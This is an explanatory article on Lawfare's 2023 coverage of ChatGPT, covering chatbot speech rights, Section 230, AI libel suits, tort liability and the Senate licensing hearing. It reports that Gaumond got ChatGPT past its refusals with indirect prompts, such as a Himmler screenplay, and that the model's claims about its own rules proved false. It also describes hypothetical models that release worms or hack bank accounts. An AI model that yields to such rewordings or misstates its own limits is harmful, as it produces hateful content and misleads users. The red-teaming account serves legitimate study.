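# Lawfare in 2023: How a National Security Law Site Covered ChatGPT and the First US Attempts to Regulate AI

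## Lawfare and its first response to ChatGPT

Lawfare is a non-profit American publication on national security law. Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer for *The Washington Post*, started it as a blog in September 2010 with law professors Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas at Austin. Goldsmith had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney had served on a detention-policy task force under Barack Obama. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In 2023, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT, Lawfare's writers turned to artificial intelligence. They debated who is responsible for a chatbot's output and whether AI developers should need a government licence, and they analysed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

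"Lawfare" means the use of law as a weapon in conflict, and the early site served readers who already knew such terms. Its contributors included legal scholars, law students and former officials of the Bush and Obama administrations. In *Welcome to Lawfare's Shiny New Website*, Wittes (2023) recalled that for 12 years the publication chose not to invest in its looks, because its business was detailed text that nobody else produced. The readership widened during Donald Trump's first presidency. In February 2017, Trump quoted a line on Twitter in which Wittes had criticised the reasoning of a court ruling against the first travel ban, although Wittes supported the ruling. The journalist Glenn Greenwald has accused the site of a courtier's mentality towards people in power, while the columnist David Ignatius has praised its fair-mindedness.

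By 2023 Lawfare produced podcasts as well as essays. *The Lawfare Podcast* offered interviews with officials, scholars and journalists on most weekdays, and on *Rational Security* Lawfare's editors discussed the week's news. Lawfare described *Arbiters of Truth* as an occasional series on the information ecosystem, meaning how news, opinion and falsehood spread. The series' feed later became *Scaling Laws*, an AI podcast that Lawfare makes with the University of Texas School of Law. The site also reposted shows by other people, including Jordan Schneider's *ChinaTalk* and *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, hosted by Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency.

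Lawfare launched its third website on 28 June 2023. The podcast had by then become its most popular product, with several times the site's traffic, so the new front page put audio and video beside the essays. The site also had a working search function for the first time in several years. Lawfare removed the word "blog" from its web address. Some databases had refused to carry Lawfare because they excluded blogs, and Wittes thought the word suggested amateurism.

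### ChatGPT reaches the site

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as an early demo, and it quickly went viral. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to a prompt. The program estimates which word is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. The resulting text can be fluent but false.

Eve Gaumond and Wittes (2023) recounted in *It Was Smart for an AI* that technology companies had long kept such systems from the public because the models tended to produce inaccurate or hateful text. OpenAI had held back an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019 for fear of misuse. It trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. As part of that work, a contractor paid people in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label toxic material, including descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse.

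Lawfare first covered ChatGPT within weeks of its release, in a reposted show. *ChatGPT Successfully Imitates a Talented Sociopath with Too Many Lawyers* (Baker, 2022), posted on 13 December, explained each part of its title. It called ChatGPT talented because it could write dozens of term papers in seconds, and a sociopath because those papers contained falsehoods, including citations of *New York Times* stories that did not exist. The lawyers were a reference to ChatGPT's refusal to write a guest's biography, which Baker thought was almost certainly for data-protection reasons. He added that users could get around such limits by rewording the question.

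AI was still a minor subject at Lawfare in early February 2023. Lawfare's list of posts for 2 to 9 February includes one AI item, a *ChinaTalk* episode about the computing power behind giant models, among items on Ukraine, Taiwan and the attack on the US Capitol. Of twelve *Lawfare Podcast* episodes listed from around March, two dealt with AI. In one, Orly Lobel argued that AI can make the world more equal, and the other was about whether ChatGPT falls under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. In early April, Lawfare ran an exchange of essays on free speech, and its weekly roundup listed a podcast on AI and cybersecurity. Around the middle of the year, it ran "Large Language Negligence", a conversation about harm from LLMs between the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Jane Bambauer. Lawfare's AI coverage had moved from reposted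 shows to its own essays and interviews. The archive lists repeat some entries, so there is no reliable count of the AI items and the speed of the growth is uncertain.

### An interview with a chatbot

Lawfare's early pieces treated ChatGPT as a speaker. In *ChatGPT Tells All*, an *Arbiters of Truth* episode of 1 February 2023, Wittes interviewed it as he would a human guest, asking about its pronouns, its effect on academic integrity, and the offensive text that Gaumond had gotten it to produce. Gaumond, a graduate student at Laval University in Canada who had helped develop language models, then came on to check its answers. The written account appeared the same day.

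Gaumond had begun her experiments in December. She asked for a song called "She Was Smart for a Woman", and ChatGPT at first wrote anthems about women who overcome prejudice. She kept asking for the heroine to fail, and on the seventh prompt it produced lyrics in which the woman cannot keep up with the men. By the next morning the system seemed to have changed, and every version ended on an encouraging note. She also asked for a story about a German train driver in February 1942. In ChatGPT's story, the trains carried troops, supplies and civilians. It left out Jewish deportees even after Gaumond described a crying woman who spoke the name Moshe.

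In the interview, about a month later, Wittes asked about both results. ChatGPT's answers stated that it would not write a poem containing the phrase "she was smart for a woman", would not write a speech about Jews in the voice of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and would not trivialise the Holocaust. Gaumond tested each statement and found all three false:

- On her second attempt she got a rap song with the phrase in it, arguably more sexist than the December lyrics. A note underneath called the phrase biased.
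- A direct request for a Himmler speech brought a refusal. Less direct questions led to a screenplay scene in which Himmler defends the extermination of the Jews before applauding SS leaders. A warning then appeared on the screen.
- ChatGPT retold the massacre of Jews at Babi Yar, near Kiev, as a children's story. One version turned the victims into pigs, and Gaumond and Wittes declined to print it in full. ChatGPT refused to go further when Gaumond asked for the pigs to survive through greed.

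The train story had since improved, and mentioned Jewish passengers on their way to concentration camps. In Gaumond and Wittes's view, rules strict enough to keep out antisemitic text had also removed Jews from the history of the Holocaust, while looser rules allowed both the history and the mockery. They thought OpenAI could not strike a balance until it stated what ChatGPT was for. A tool for academics might favour accuracy, and one for artists might favour equality.

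The prompts showed that ChatGPT could fail with little effort from the user, but not how often it failed, because they came from one person and OpenAI was altering the system at the time. The finding about the interview is better supported. ChatGPT's statements about its own rules did not predict what it would write. It generated them word by word, as it did its songs, or, Gaumond and Wittes supposed, drew them from canned answers. A listener therefore learns little from an interview about what such a system will do, however natural the conversation sounds.

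### Whose speech is it?

Two months later, in *A Machine With First Amendment Rights*, published on 31 March, Wittes (2023) considered the idea of a speaking machine under constitutional law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government, but not private companies, from abridging "the freedom of speech". Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, had remarked at a conference on cybersecurity and journalism that any attempt to regulate content would face this limit. Wittes worked out the implications of that remark in four steps.

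1. LLMs produce expression. They write text and create images, and the First Amendment would cover all of it if people had made it. That the material derives from other people's work is no objection, because the amendment protects expression whether or not it is original.
2. The companies that run LLMs have First Amendment rights. Newspaper companies have long used big machines to publish, and the law protects them. Wittes asked readers to think of OpenAI as no different, for this purpose, from the New York Times Company.
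3. OpenAI may control ChatGPT as it likes. It can retrain the system or unplug it, so against its owner ChatGPT has no rights at all.
4. The government may restrict ChatGPT's output only where it could restrict speech, as with defamation, incitement or copyright infringement. Formally the right belongs to OpenAI. For a regulator, Wittes wrote, that is "a distinction without a difference", since the machine's output enjoys the same protection either way.

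Wittes told readers to take the claim seriously but not literally. He thought each step rested on settled law, yet the conclusion could not be correct. The argument depends most on the second step. Wittes noted that a newspaper's presses print what its staff have written, while ChatGPT composes the text itself, but he set this difference aside.

Rozenshtein (2023), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota and is an editor at Lawfare, replied four days later in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*. He agreed that the First Amendment would limit any regulation of LLMs, but objected to the fourth step. Free speech has three usual justifications: the self-fulfilment of speakers, a marketplace of ideas that benefits listeners, and democratic control of government. On this view, the law gives corporations rights because doing so is supposed to serve those purposes, which doesn't require believing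 that a corporation is a person. A chatbot's "rights" would likewise be shorthand for limits on government that protect the people who learn from ChatGPT or use it to communicate.

Rozenshtein thought that going further and giving OpenAI a right to free speech through its product would be "a potential disaster." The government would then have to justify every rule that infringed the company's rights, even when the rule clearly did more good than harm.

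How far apart Wittes and Rozenshtein are depends on the law in question. If Congress banned chatbots from discussing a political subject, OpenAI and its users would both lose, and it would hardly matter whose right a court invoked, so Wittes's phrase "distinction without a difference" fits. It doesn't fit a state law requiring OpenAI to disclose when it had instructed ChatGPT to favour one party. Under the newspaper analogy, the company could resist that law much as a newspaper would resist an order to annotate its editorials. A court that followed Rozenshtein would first ask what the rule did for users, and might well uphold it.

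Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, challenged a more basic premise of the argument. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argued that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer is not, because it built a system that can express almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject. The user is not either, because the user asks a question to get something other than their own thoughts. The AI has no constitutional rights. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company cannot claim as protected speech what no human has expressed.

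Salib was concerned that treating AI output as fully protected speech could block safety laws. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to a law that restricts protected speech because of its content, which means the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A ban on instructions for making VX, a nerve agent, might pass. But users find ways around a model's training, so Salib wanted regulators to be able to act on milder warning signs too, such as a model giving a recipe for tear gas or rat poison. A rule that broad might fail strict scrutiny. He therefore placed AI output in a less protected category, where laws face easier tests, along with tools for speaking and speech that people have an interest in hearing even though its speaker has no rights.

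This puts Salib in direct conflict with Wittes and fairly close to Rozenshtein, whose view Salib called "broadly compatible" with his own. Both start from the rights of the people who use the system, but they disagree about how strong those rights are. Rozenshtein would be sceptical of any regulation, while Salib would leave lawmakers wide discretion. The strength of listeners' rights remains in dispute. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also begins with listeners and concludes that AI output has full protection. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites a case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. So even if Salib is right that the speaker has no rights, courts may not apply the lenient tests he wants.

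Judges have shown some doubt about Wittes's second step. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case on how social media companies moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI tool decide what to remove. Lawfare later discussed this passage. Another Lawfare essay drew the opposite lesson from the case and argued that laws aimed at LLMs should face strict scrutiny.

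Wittes returned to his essay in late 2024 on *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, a podcast from the free speech organisation FIRE. He described the essay as exploratory and deliberately provocative. Its conclusion was the logical extension of existing doctrine, he said, "and it is repulsive". He said that all nine justices would deny that machines have First Amendment rights, and that the Supreme Court could declare that its earlier cases don't apply to AI. He also narrowed his claim to a machine "discussing stuff in public on its own". The rights in a deepfake, a fabricated but realistic image or recording, belong to the person who distributes it, he said. The narrower claim fits poorly with his original example, since ChatGPT wrote in answer to a user's prompt. He still maintained that unless the doctrine changes, the regulator of a chatbot is the company that owns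 it.

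## Whether a chatbot's maker can be sued for what it says

In early 2023 it was unclear whether American law allowed someone defamed by a chatbot's output to sue the company behind it. Under Section 230, someone libeled on Facebook can sue the user who posted the libel but not Facebook. On 22 February 2023, Matt Perault argued in Lawfare that OpenAI would not get this protection for ChatGPT.

### The test in Section 230

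Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, listed three questions that a judge asks when a company invokes the law:

1. Does the company provide or use an interactive computer service, the law's term for a host such as a website or a search engine?
2. Does the plaintiff want to hold the company liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did another "information content provider", meaning someone who creates or develops content, supply the material in dispute?

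The company is immune only if all three answers are yes. The last answer is in doubt for chatbots, because the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material as a content provider. A company that helped develop the material is therefore not immune, even if someone else also contributed to it.

Suppose a chatbot only ranks existing web pages. A user types in a mayor's name, and the top result is a blog post that falsely accuses the mayor of taking bribes. If the mayor sues the chatbot's maker for libel, the court dismisses the suit because the maker runs an online service, the suit treats it as a publisher, and the blogger wrote the accusation. The mayor has to sue the blogger instead.

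Now suppose the user asks who the mayor is, and the chatbot's answer includes a bribery charge that appears on no web page. The maker still runs an online service, and the suit still treats it as a publisher. But the user only asked a question, and the people who wrote the training text never accused this mayor of anything. The charge first appeared in the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot's maker is at least partly responsible for it. The maker therefore has no immunity, though the mayor still has to prove libel.

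### Perault's forecast

Perault, then at the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina, found it difficult to imagine a court deciding otherwise when an LLM drafts text or summarises search results. He pointed out that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets. He acknowledged that the answer would depend on the product, and that an LLM that only ranked search results might keep its immunity.

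He wrote the day after the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American whom ISIS terrorists killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google over ISIS videos on YouTube, and the justices were considering whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI generates poetry and polemics, which he said "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. He then said "Let's assume that's right" and used the remark as a premise for a question about recommendations. He later told Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, that algorithms can generate content just as people can, according to the transcript that Tech Policy Press published. Blatt agreed that a service could in principle be liable for content that went beyond sorting.

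Gorsuch took his verbs from Section 230's description of protected software. One of them is "digest", and a summary is arguably a digest, so AI companies could argue that the law protects a chatbot's summaries. Perault's argument is therefore stronger for text that a chatbot drafts than for summaries.

On 18 May, three months after the essay, the U.S. Supreme Court justices declined to address Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a three-page unsigned opinion. They had just rejected nearly identical claims against Twitter under the same anti-terrorism statute, so the Gonzalez family's complaint seemed to fail whether or not Google had immunity.

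Perault did not welcome the outcome he predicted. If any prompt could lead to a lawsuit, he thought, companies would restrict what LLMs could do, admit only vetted users, or withdraw from some states. They would also suppress lawful speech to be safe. Google and Microsoft could afford the lawyers, but start-ups could not. He considered several reforms:

- Congress could delete "in part" from the definition of a content provider. This would protect LLMs that answer prompts, but also widen immunity for every other platform.
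- It could exempt LLMs by name. Perault thought this too generous, because companies would have too little reason to prevent illegal output.
- It could pass a separate law giving LLMs narrow immunity that expired after two years. Companies could still be liable in some cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes. Researchers would get data, and government-funded audit committees would recommend a permanent rule.

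He preferred the temporary law. Deleting "in part" might not have the effect he expected, since a court could find a chatbot wholly responsible for an invented bribery charge. He thought none of these options was politically feasible, and wrote that the most likely outcome was that Congress would "stand still while courts take the lead".

### The case for immunity

Lawfare editors Quinta Jurecic and Alan Rozenshtein then hosted a podcast debate between Perault and Jess Miers, who was legal advocacy counsel at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association. Miers had earlier worked in public policy at Google, according to Stanford Law School's *Jess Miers*, and later became a law professor at the University of Akron. Perault went on to lead AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

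In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, Miers began with a ruling on Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. The court denied the site immunity for drop-down menus that allegedly led users to discriminate, but granted it for a blank box marked "additional comments". She read the ruling to mean that a service becomes a co-creator of content only when it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful. Courts had also protected text assembled by software, including Google's search snippets and autocomplete suggestions. She argued that ChatGPT resembles the blank box and the snippets because it writes nothing until a user asks and builds its answers from other people's text.

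The comparison works well when the user supplies the unlawful part, for example by giving ChatGPT a false story and asking for a press release. It works badly for the invented bribery charge, because a snippet repeats what someone else wrote on a page, and no page contains the charge. The charge is unlawful because it is false and damaging, and the model contributed that. Miers told a commenter that the argument that ChatGPT remixes existing content "isn't the strongest" and that she relied more on the argument that the user is the creator. But a user who innocently asks about a mayor has not created a libel. Miers's "neutral tools" reasoning faced a further difficulty, since Gorsuch had objected that the phrase is not in the statute and doubted that any algorithm is neutral.

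Like Miers, Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu concluded in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 would protect ChatGPT's makers in many cases, although they warned that the complexity of the analysis would itself be costly. Miers and Perault hardly differed on policy. She quoted his warning about costs at length and added that users could bait a chatbot into unlawful answers to sue.

Miers has since changed her mind about the law. In January 2026, in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she described chatbots as tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial choices. She argued that developers are therefore "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 does not cover them. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards. This is close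 to Perault's 2023 position.

### Libel without a liar

The mayor in the example has a real counterpart, the mayor of a town outside Melbourne, who threatened to sue after ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. *Eugene Volokh on AI Libel* (2023), a podcast episode of 26 April by Patja, Rozenshtein and Volokh, opened with his case and considered whether such a suit could succeed in America. Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, had drafted a paper on the subject, "Large Libel Models?".

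He thought Section 230 would not block such a lawsuit. Someone libeled on Facebook can still sue the author of the post, even though Facebook is immune. Immunity for a chatbot's maker would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", because there is no other author.

Libel law's state-of-mind requirement is a harder problem. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Despite the name, ill will is not required. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. An LLM has no knowledge in the legal sense, and its developers cannot foresee each false sentence it will produce.

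Volokh's solution, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, was to look for malice in the company after it receives a complaint. Suppose a man reports that ChatGPT attributes invented quotations to him and describes a federal prosecution that never happened. OpenAI can check this with a search, then filter the false claim out of the model's output without retraining the model. Volokh argued that if the company does not act fairly promptly, it is knowingly communicating a falsehood. He compared such a company to a reporter who ignores a subject's denial, and to a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel.

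He admitted that a filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent mentions, but he wanted to make the company prove that a reasonable filter was impossible. He would not make companies investigate genuine disputes of fact, such as an allegation printed in a credible newspaper.

The episode also covered whether private lawsuits or government regulation would handle the problem better. Volokh's rule needs no new agency, since judges can derive it from existing libel law. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he conceded that allowing any such claims would bring many more, with or without merit. Lawsuits also depend on people knowing they have been libeled, and because chatbot conversations are private, a person may lose a job over an answer they never see. A regulator could require companies to test for false accusations before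 anyone complained, though its rules would be subject to the First Amendment limits that Wittes and Rozenshtein had debated weeks earlier.

### The bill that would have settled the question

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed immunity from civil claims and criminal charges where the underlying conduct involved an online service's use or provision of generative AI. Losing this defence would not in itself have made companies liable.

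The bill went further than Perault's reading of existing law. If generative AI did the ranking in the first mayor example, the service might lose its immunity even though a blogger wrote the accusation. Reason criticised the bill's blanket approach because responsibility may lie partly with a user who manipulates the system. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. The two senators also proposed a wider framework for AI that included the same change.

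### From false statements to physical harm

In 2024, Lawfare's writers turned to injuries that libel law does not cover. Sharkey (2024) mentioned in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* an AI system that had put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. Lawyers approach such cases through tort law, under which people pay for the harm they do to others. A tort claim can also avoid Section 230, because a claim about how a company designed its product may not treat the company as a publisher, in which case it doesn't matter who supplied the words. Miers had acknowledged in 2023 that courts were accepting some such claims.

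Products liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, but courts have been reluctant to call information a product. In one case, people who fell severely ill after using a mushroom guide sued its publisher and lost because the court regarded the book's content as "pure thought and expression". Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposed asking whether a company mass-produces a thing and exposes the public to widespread harm, instead of whether the thing is tangible. Under this test, ChatGPT would count as a product, since everyone receives the same underlying system. An AI agent trained on one law firm's work might be a service.

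A plaintiff could then argue that the design was defective, and in most states a jury would weigh the product's benefits against its risks. The plaintiff could also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger, including one it discovered after release. Sharkey compared AI to medicines. Regulators review a drug before sale, but lawsuits reveal risks that appear only when millions of people take it. Perault wanted to suspend most liability for two years while researchers gathered evidence, whereas Sharkey expected liability to produce the evidence.

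Courts were divided on her premise. A California state court held that social media platforms were not products, partly because each user's experience differs, and that reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot. A federal court in the same state considered each platform feature separately and let product claims proceed.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, considered harm on a larger scale from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They imagined a company that prompts its model to write a computer worm during testing and lets the worm escape. In another scenario, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the last, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without adequate safeguards. The developer could be liable in each case if it had failed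 to take reasonable care.

Much would depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable. Courts often excuse a company when a third party's unforeseeable misuse caused the harm. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, so they would find it harder to argue that it was unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

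van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that lawsuits could do the job alone. A victim of a hacked bank account may never learn that AI was involved. No company can pay damages beyond its resources, so the prospect of a catastrophe deters it too little. Most cases settle, which leaves few precedents. Negligence law may even discourage a company from studying its model's dangers, because the records could help a future plaintiff. They therefore wanted regulation first and tort law as a supplement, and they advised against any shield for frontier developers as broad as Section 230.

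### The cases up to late 2026

Courts have since tested both kinds of claim. In the first major libel case, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on several independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets them out. The journalist had seen disclaimers and did not believe the answer, so it conveyed no defamatory meaning to him. Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. The judge also refused to treat the release of an error-prone model as negligence in itself. None of these grounds depended on Section 230, and the case did not test Volokh's theory because Walters had never asked for a retraction.

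Two suits against Google come closer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google failed in July 2026 to get a case by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) called Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational" because it involves a chatbot that allegedly incriminated its own maker. Gaumond's experiments are a reason for caution about such statements, because what ChatGPT said in them about its own rules was false.

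James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, has a more conventional theory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life in prison "according to Wikipedia", when Wikipedia contained no such claim. If so, Google cannot easily name Wikipedia as the source. He also alleges that the false statements continued through late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them, which is the situation Volokh described. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed that month. So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that a Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google disputes the ruling.

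The leading case on physical harm began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando. Miers recounted in *Human Problems* (2026) that Setzer had become romantically attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, which raised a First Amendment defense. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was roughly the opening Sharkey had hoped for. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

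In a later suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Van der Merwe and colleagues had anticipated this dispute over foreseeability. The widow also rejects the company's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

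State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, described the main charge as false claims of safety, alongside complaints about children's data. Section 230 is less useful to OpenAI against that charge, because the company's assurances to parents are its own words, regardless of who counts as the author of ChatGPT's answers. The states also warn of AI agents committing computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Two years earlier, Lawfare's writers had presented such events as hypotheticals.

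California's governor signed two laws in October 2025 that address parts of the problem, and both took effect the following January. One requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue over violations that injure them. The other bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither law can alter Section 230, which is federal law.

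## The Altman hearing and the proposal to license AI developers

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, whereas a lawsuit can begin only after someone suffers harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for such a regime on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it with a software imitation of his voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Dick Durbin's surprise that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

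### What the three witnesses wanted

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and have outside experts audit the results.

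Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the licensing threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to train a model, though the figure would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents. A regulator can estimate computing power before training starts but can test abilities only once a model exists, so it would be hard to use a capability threshold to decide who needs permission to begin training.

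Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He did not want licences for the models that existed at the time.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely. If a company is going to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also asked for an agency that could recall products and for public funding of safety research. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model,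 but he told the senators that he was more concerned about mass release than about research. Altman opposed a pause and thought audits and safety standards mattered more.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would assess those systems for bias and other harms, and people would have to be told when they were dealing with a machine. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said "I don't think so", although she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

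Hirono pointed out that Montgomery's plan would be difficult to apply to a program that can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator can write rules for a bank that screens loan applicants with AI because the bank has chosen that use, but ChatGPT's users choose how to use it with each prompt.

### Section 230 and the right to sue

Graham also asked whether OpenAI claimed Section 230 protection. Altman said it did not and that he didn't think the law was the right framework. His answer matched Perault's forecast in Lawfare three months earlier, but it did not settle how courts would rule. Marcus, like Perault, distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. Montgomery said IBM wanted liability to depend on whether a company had taken reasonable care.

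Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would work because he thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action. Altman thought people could already sue, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus replied that Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that litigation can take a decade or more. He also doubted that existing law could deal with mass-produced misinformation, where no single false statement does much of the damage. Hawley asked if he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did.

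Hawley said it would be easy to declare that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. The next month, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do that.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 the two senators announced a wider plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, has five parts:

1. **Licensing.** An independent oversight body would register and license certain developers.
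2. **Legal accountability.** The oversight body and private individuals could take companies to court over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and would directly ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.
3. **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
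4. **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety. Users would know when they were dealing with AI, providers would mark deepfakes, and a public database would record failures that caused harm.
5. **Consumers and children.** People would receive notice when AI made decisions about them, and could ask for a human review. They would control the use of their personal data, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

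Companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's worry about regulatory capture.

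The framework combined ideas that the witnesses had presented as alternatives. The licensing proposal came from Altman, the category of risky uses resembled Montgomery's, and the lawsuits came from Hawley. The framework also went further than Altman had asked, because it covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, while he wanted to license future systems.

In their framework, the senators gave examples of models that would need a licence but set no threshold of computing power or ability, and they did not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk". They also did not say whether a developer would need the licence before training or only before release, what test result would justify a refusal, or how the rules would treat a model that anyone can download. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would need to define the key elements before anyone could license AI firms.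 According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

### Lawfare's podcasts on the hearing

Lawfare appears to have published little specifically about the hearing or the senators' framework. Most of the commentary came from Stewart Baker's *Cyberlaw Podcast*, and the essays on licensing mentioned the framework only briefly.

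A week after the hearing, Baker released an episode of *The Cyberlaw Podcast* called "Sam Altman-Fried Comes to Washington". The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had lobbied for regulation of cryptocurrency before his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and prosecutors charged him with fraud. In the episode notes, Baker compared Altman to "another Sam" who had embraced regulation (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2023). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thought it more accurate to say that Altman had done the opposite of everything Mark Zuckerberg did when he testified. Lawfare's *Latest in Cyberlaw Podcast* lists the episodes before and after this one but omits it, so Lawfare may not have reposted it.

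The comparison was a joke about manner, and Bankman-Fried's alleged fraud has no bearing on whether AI needs licences. In the next episode, Baker's guests made a more useful criticism of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had also called for regulation. They observed that he was advocating a process that Microsoft could master pretty easily.

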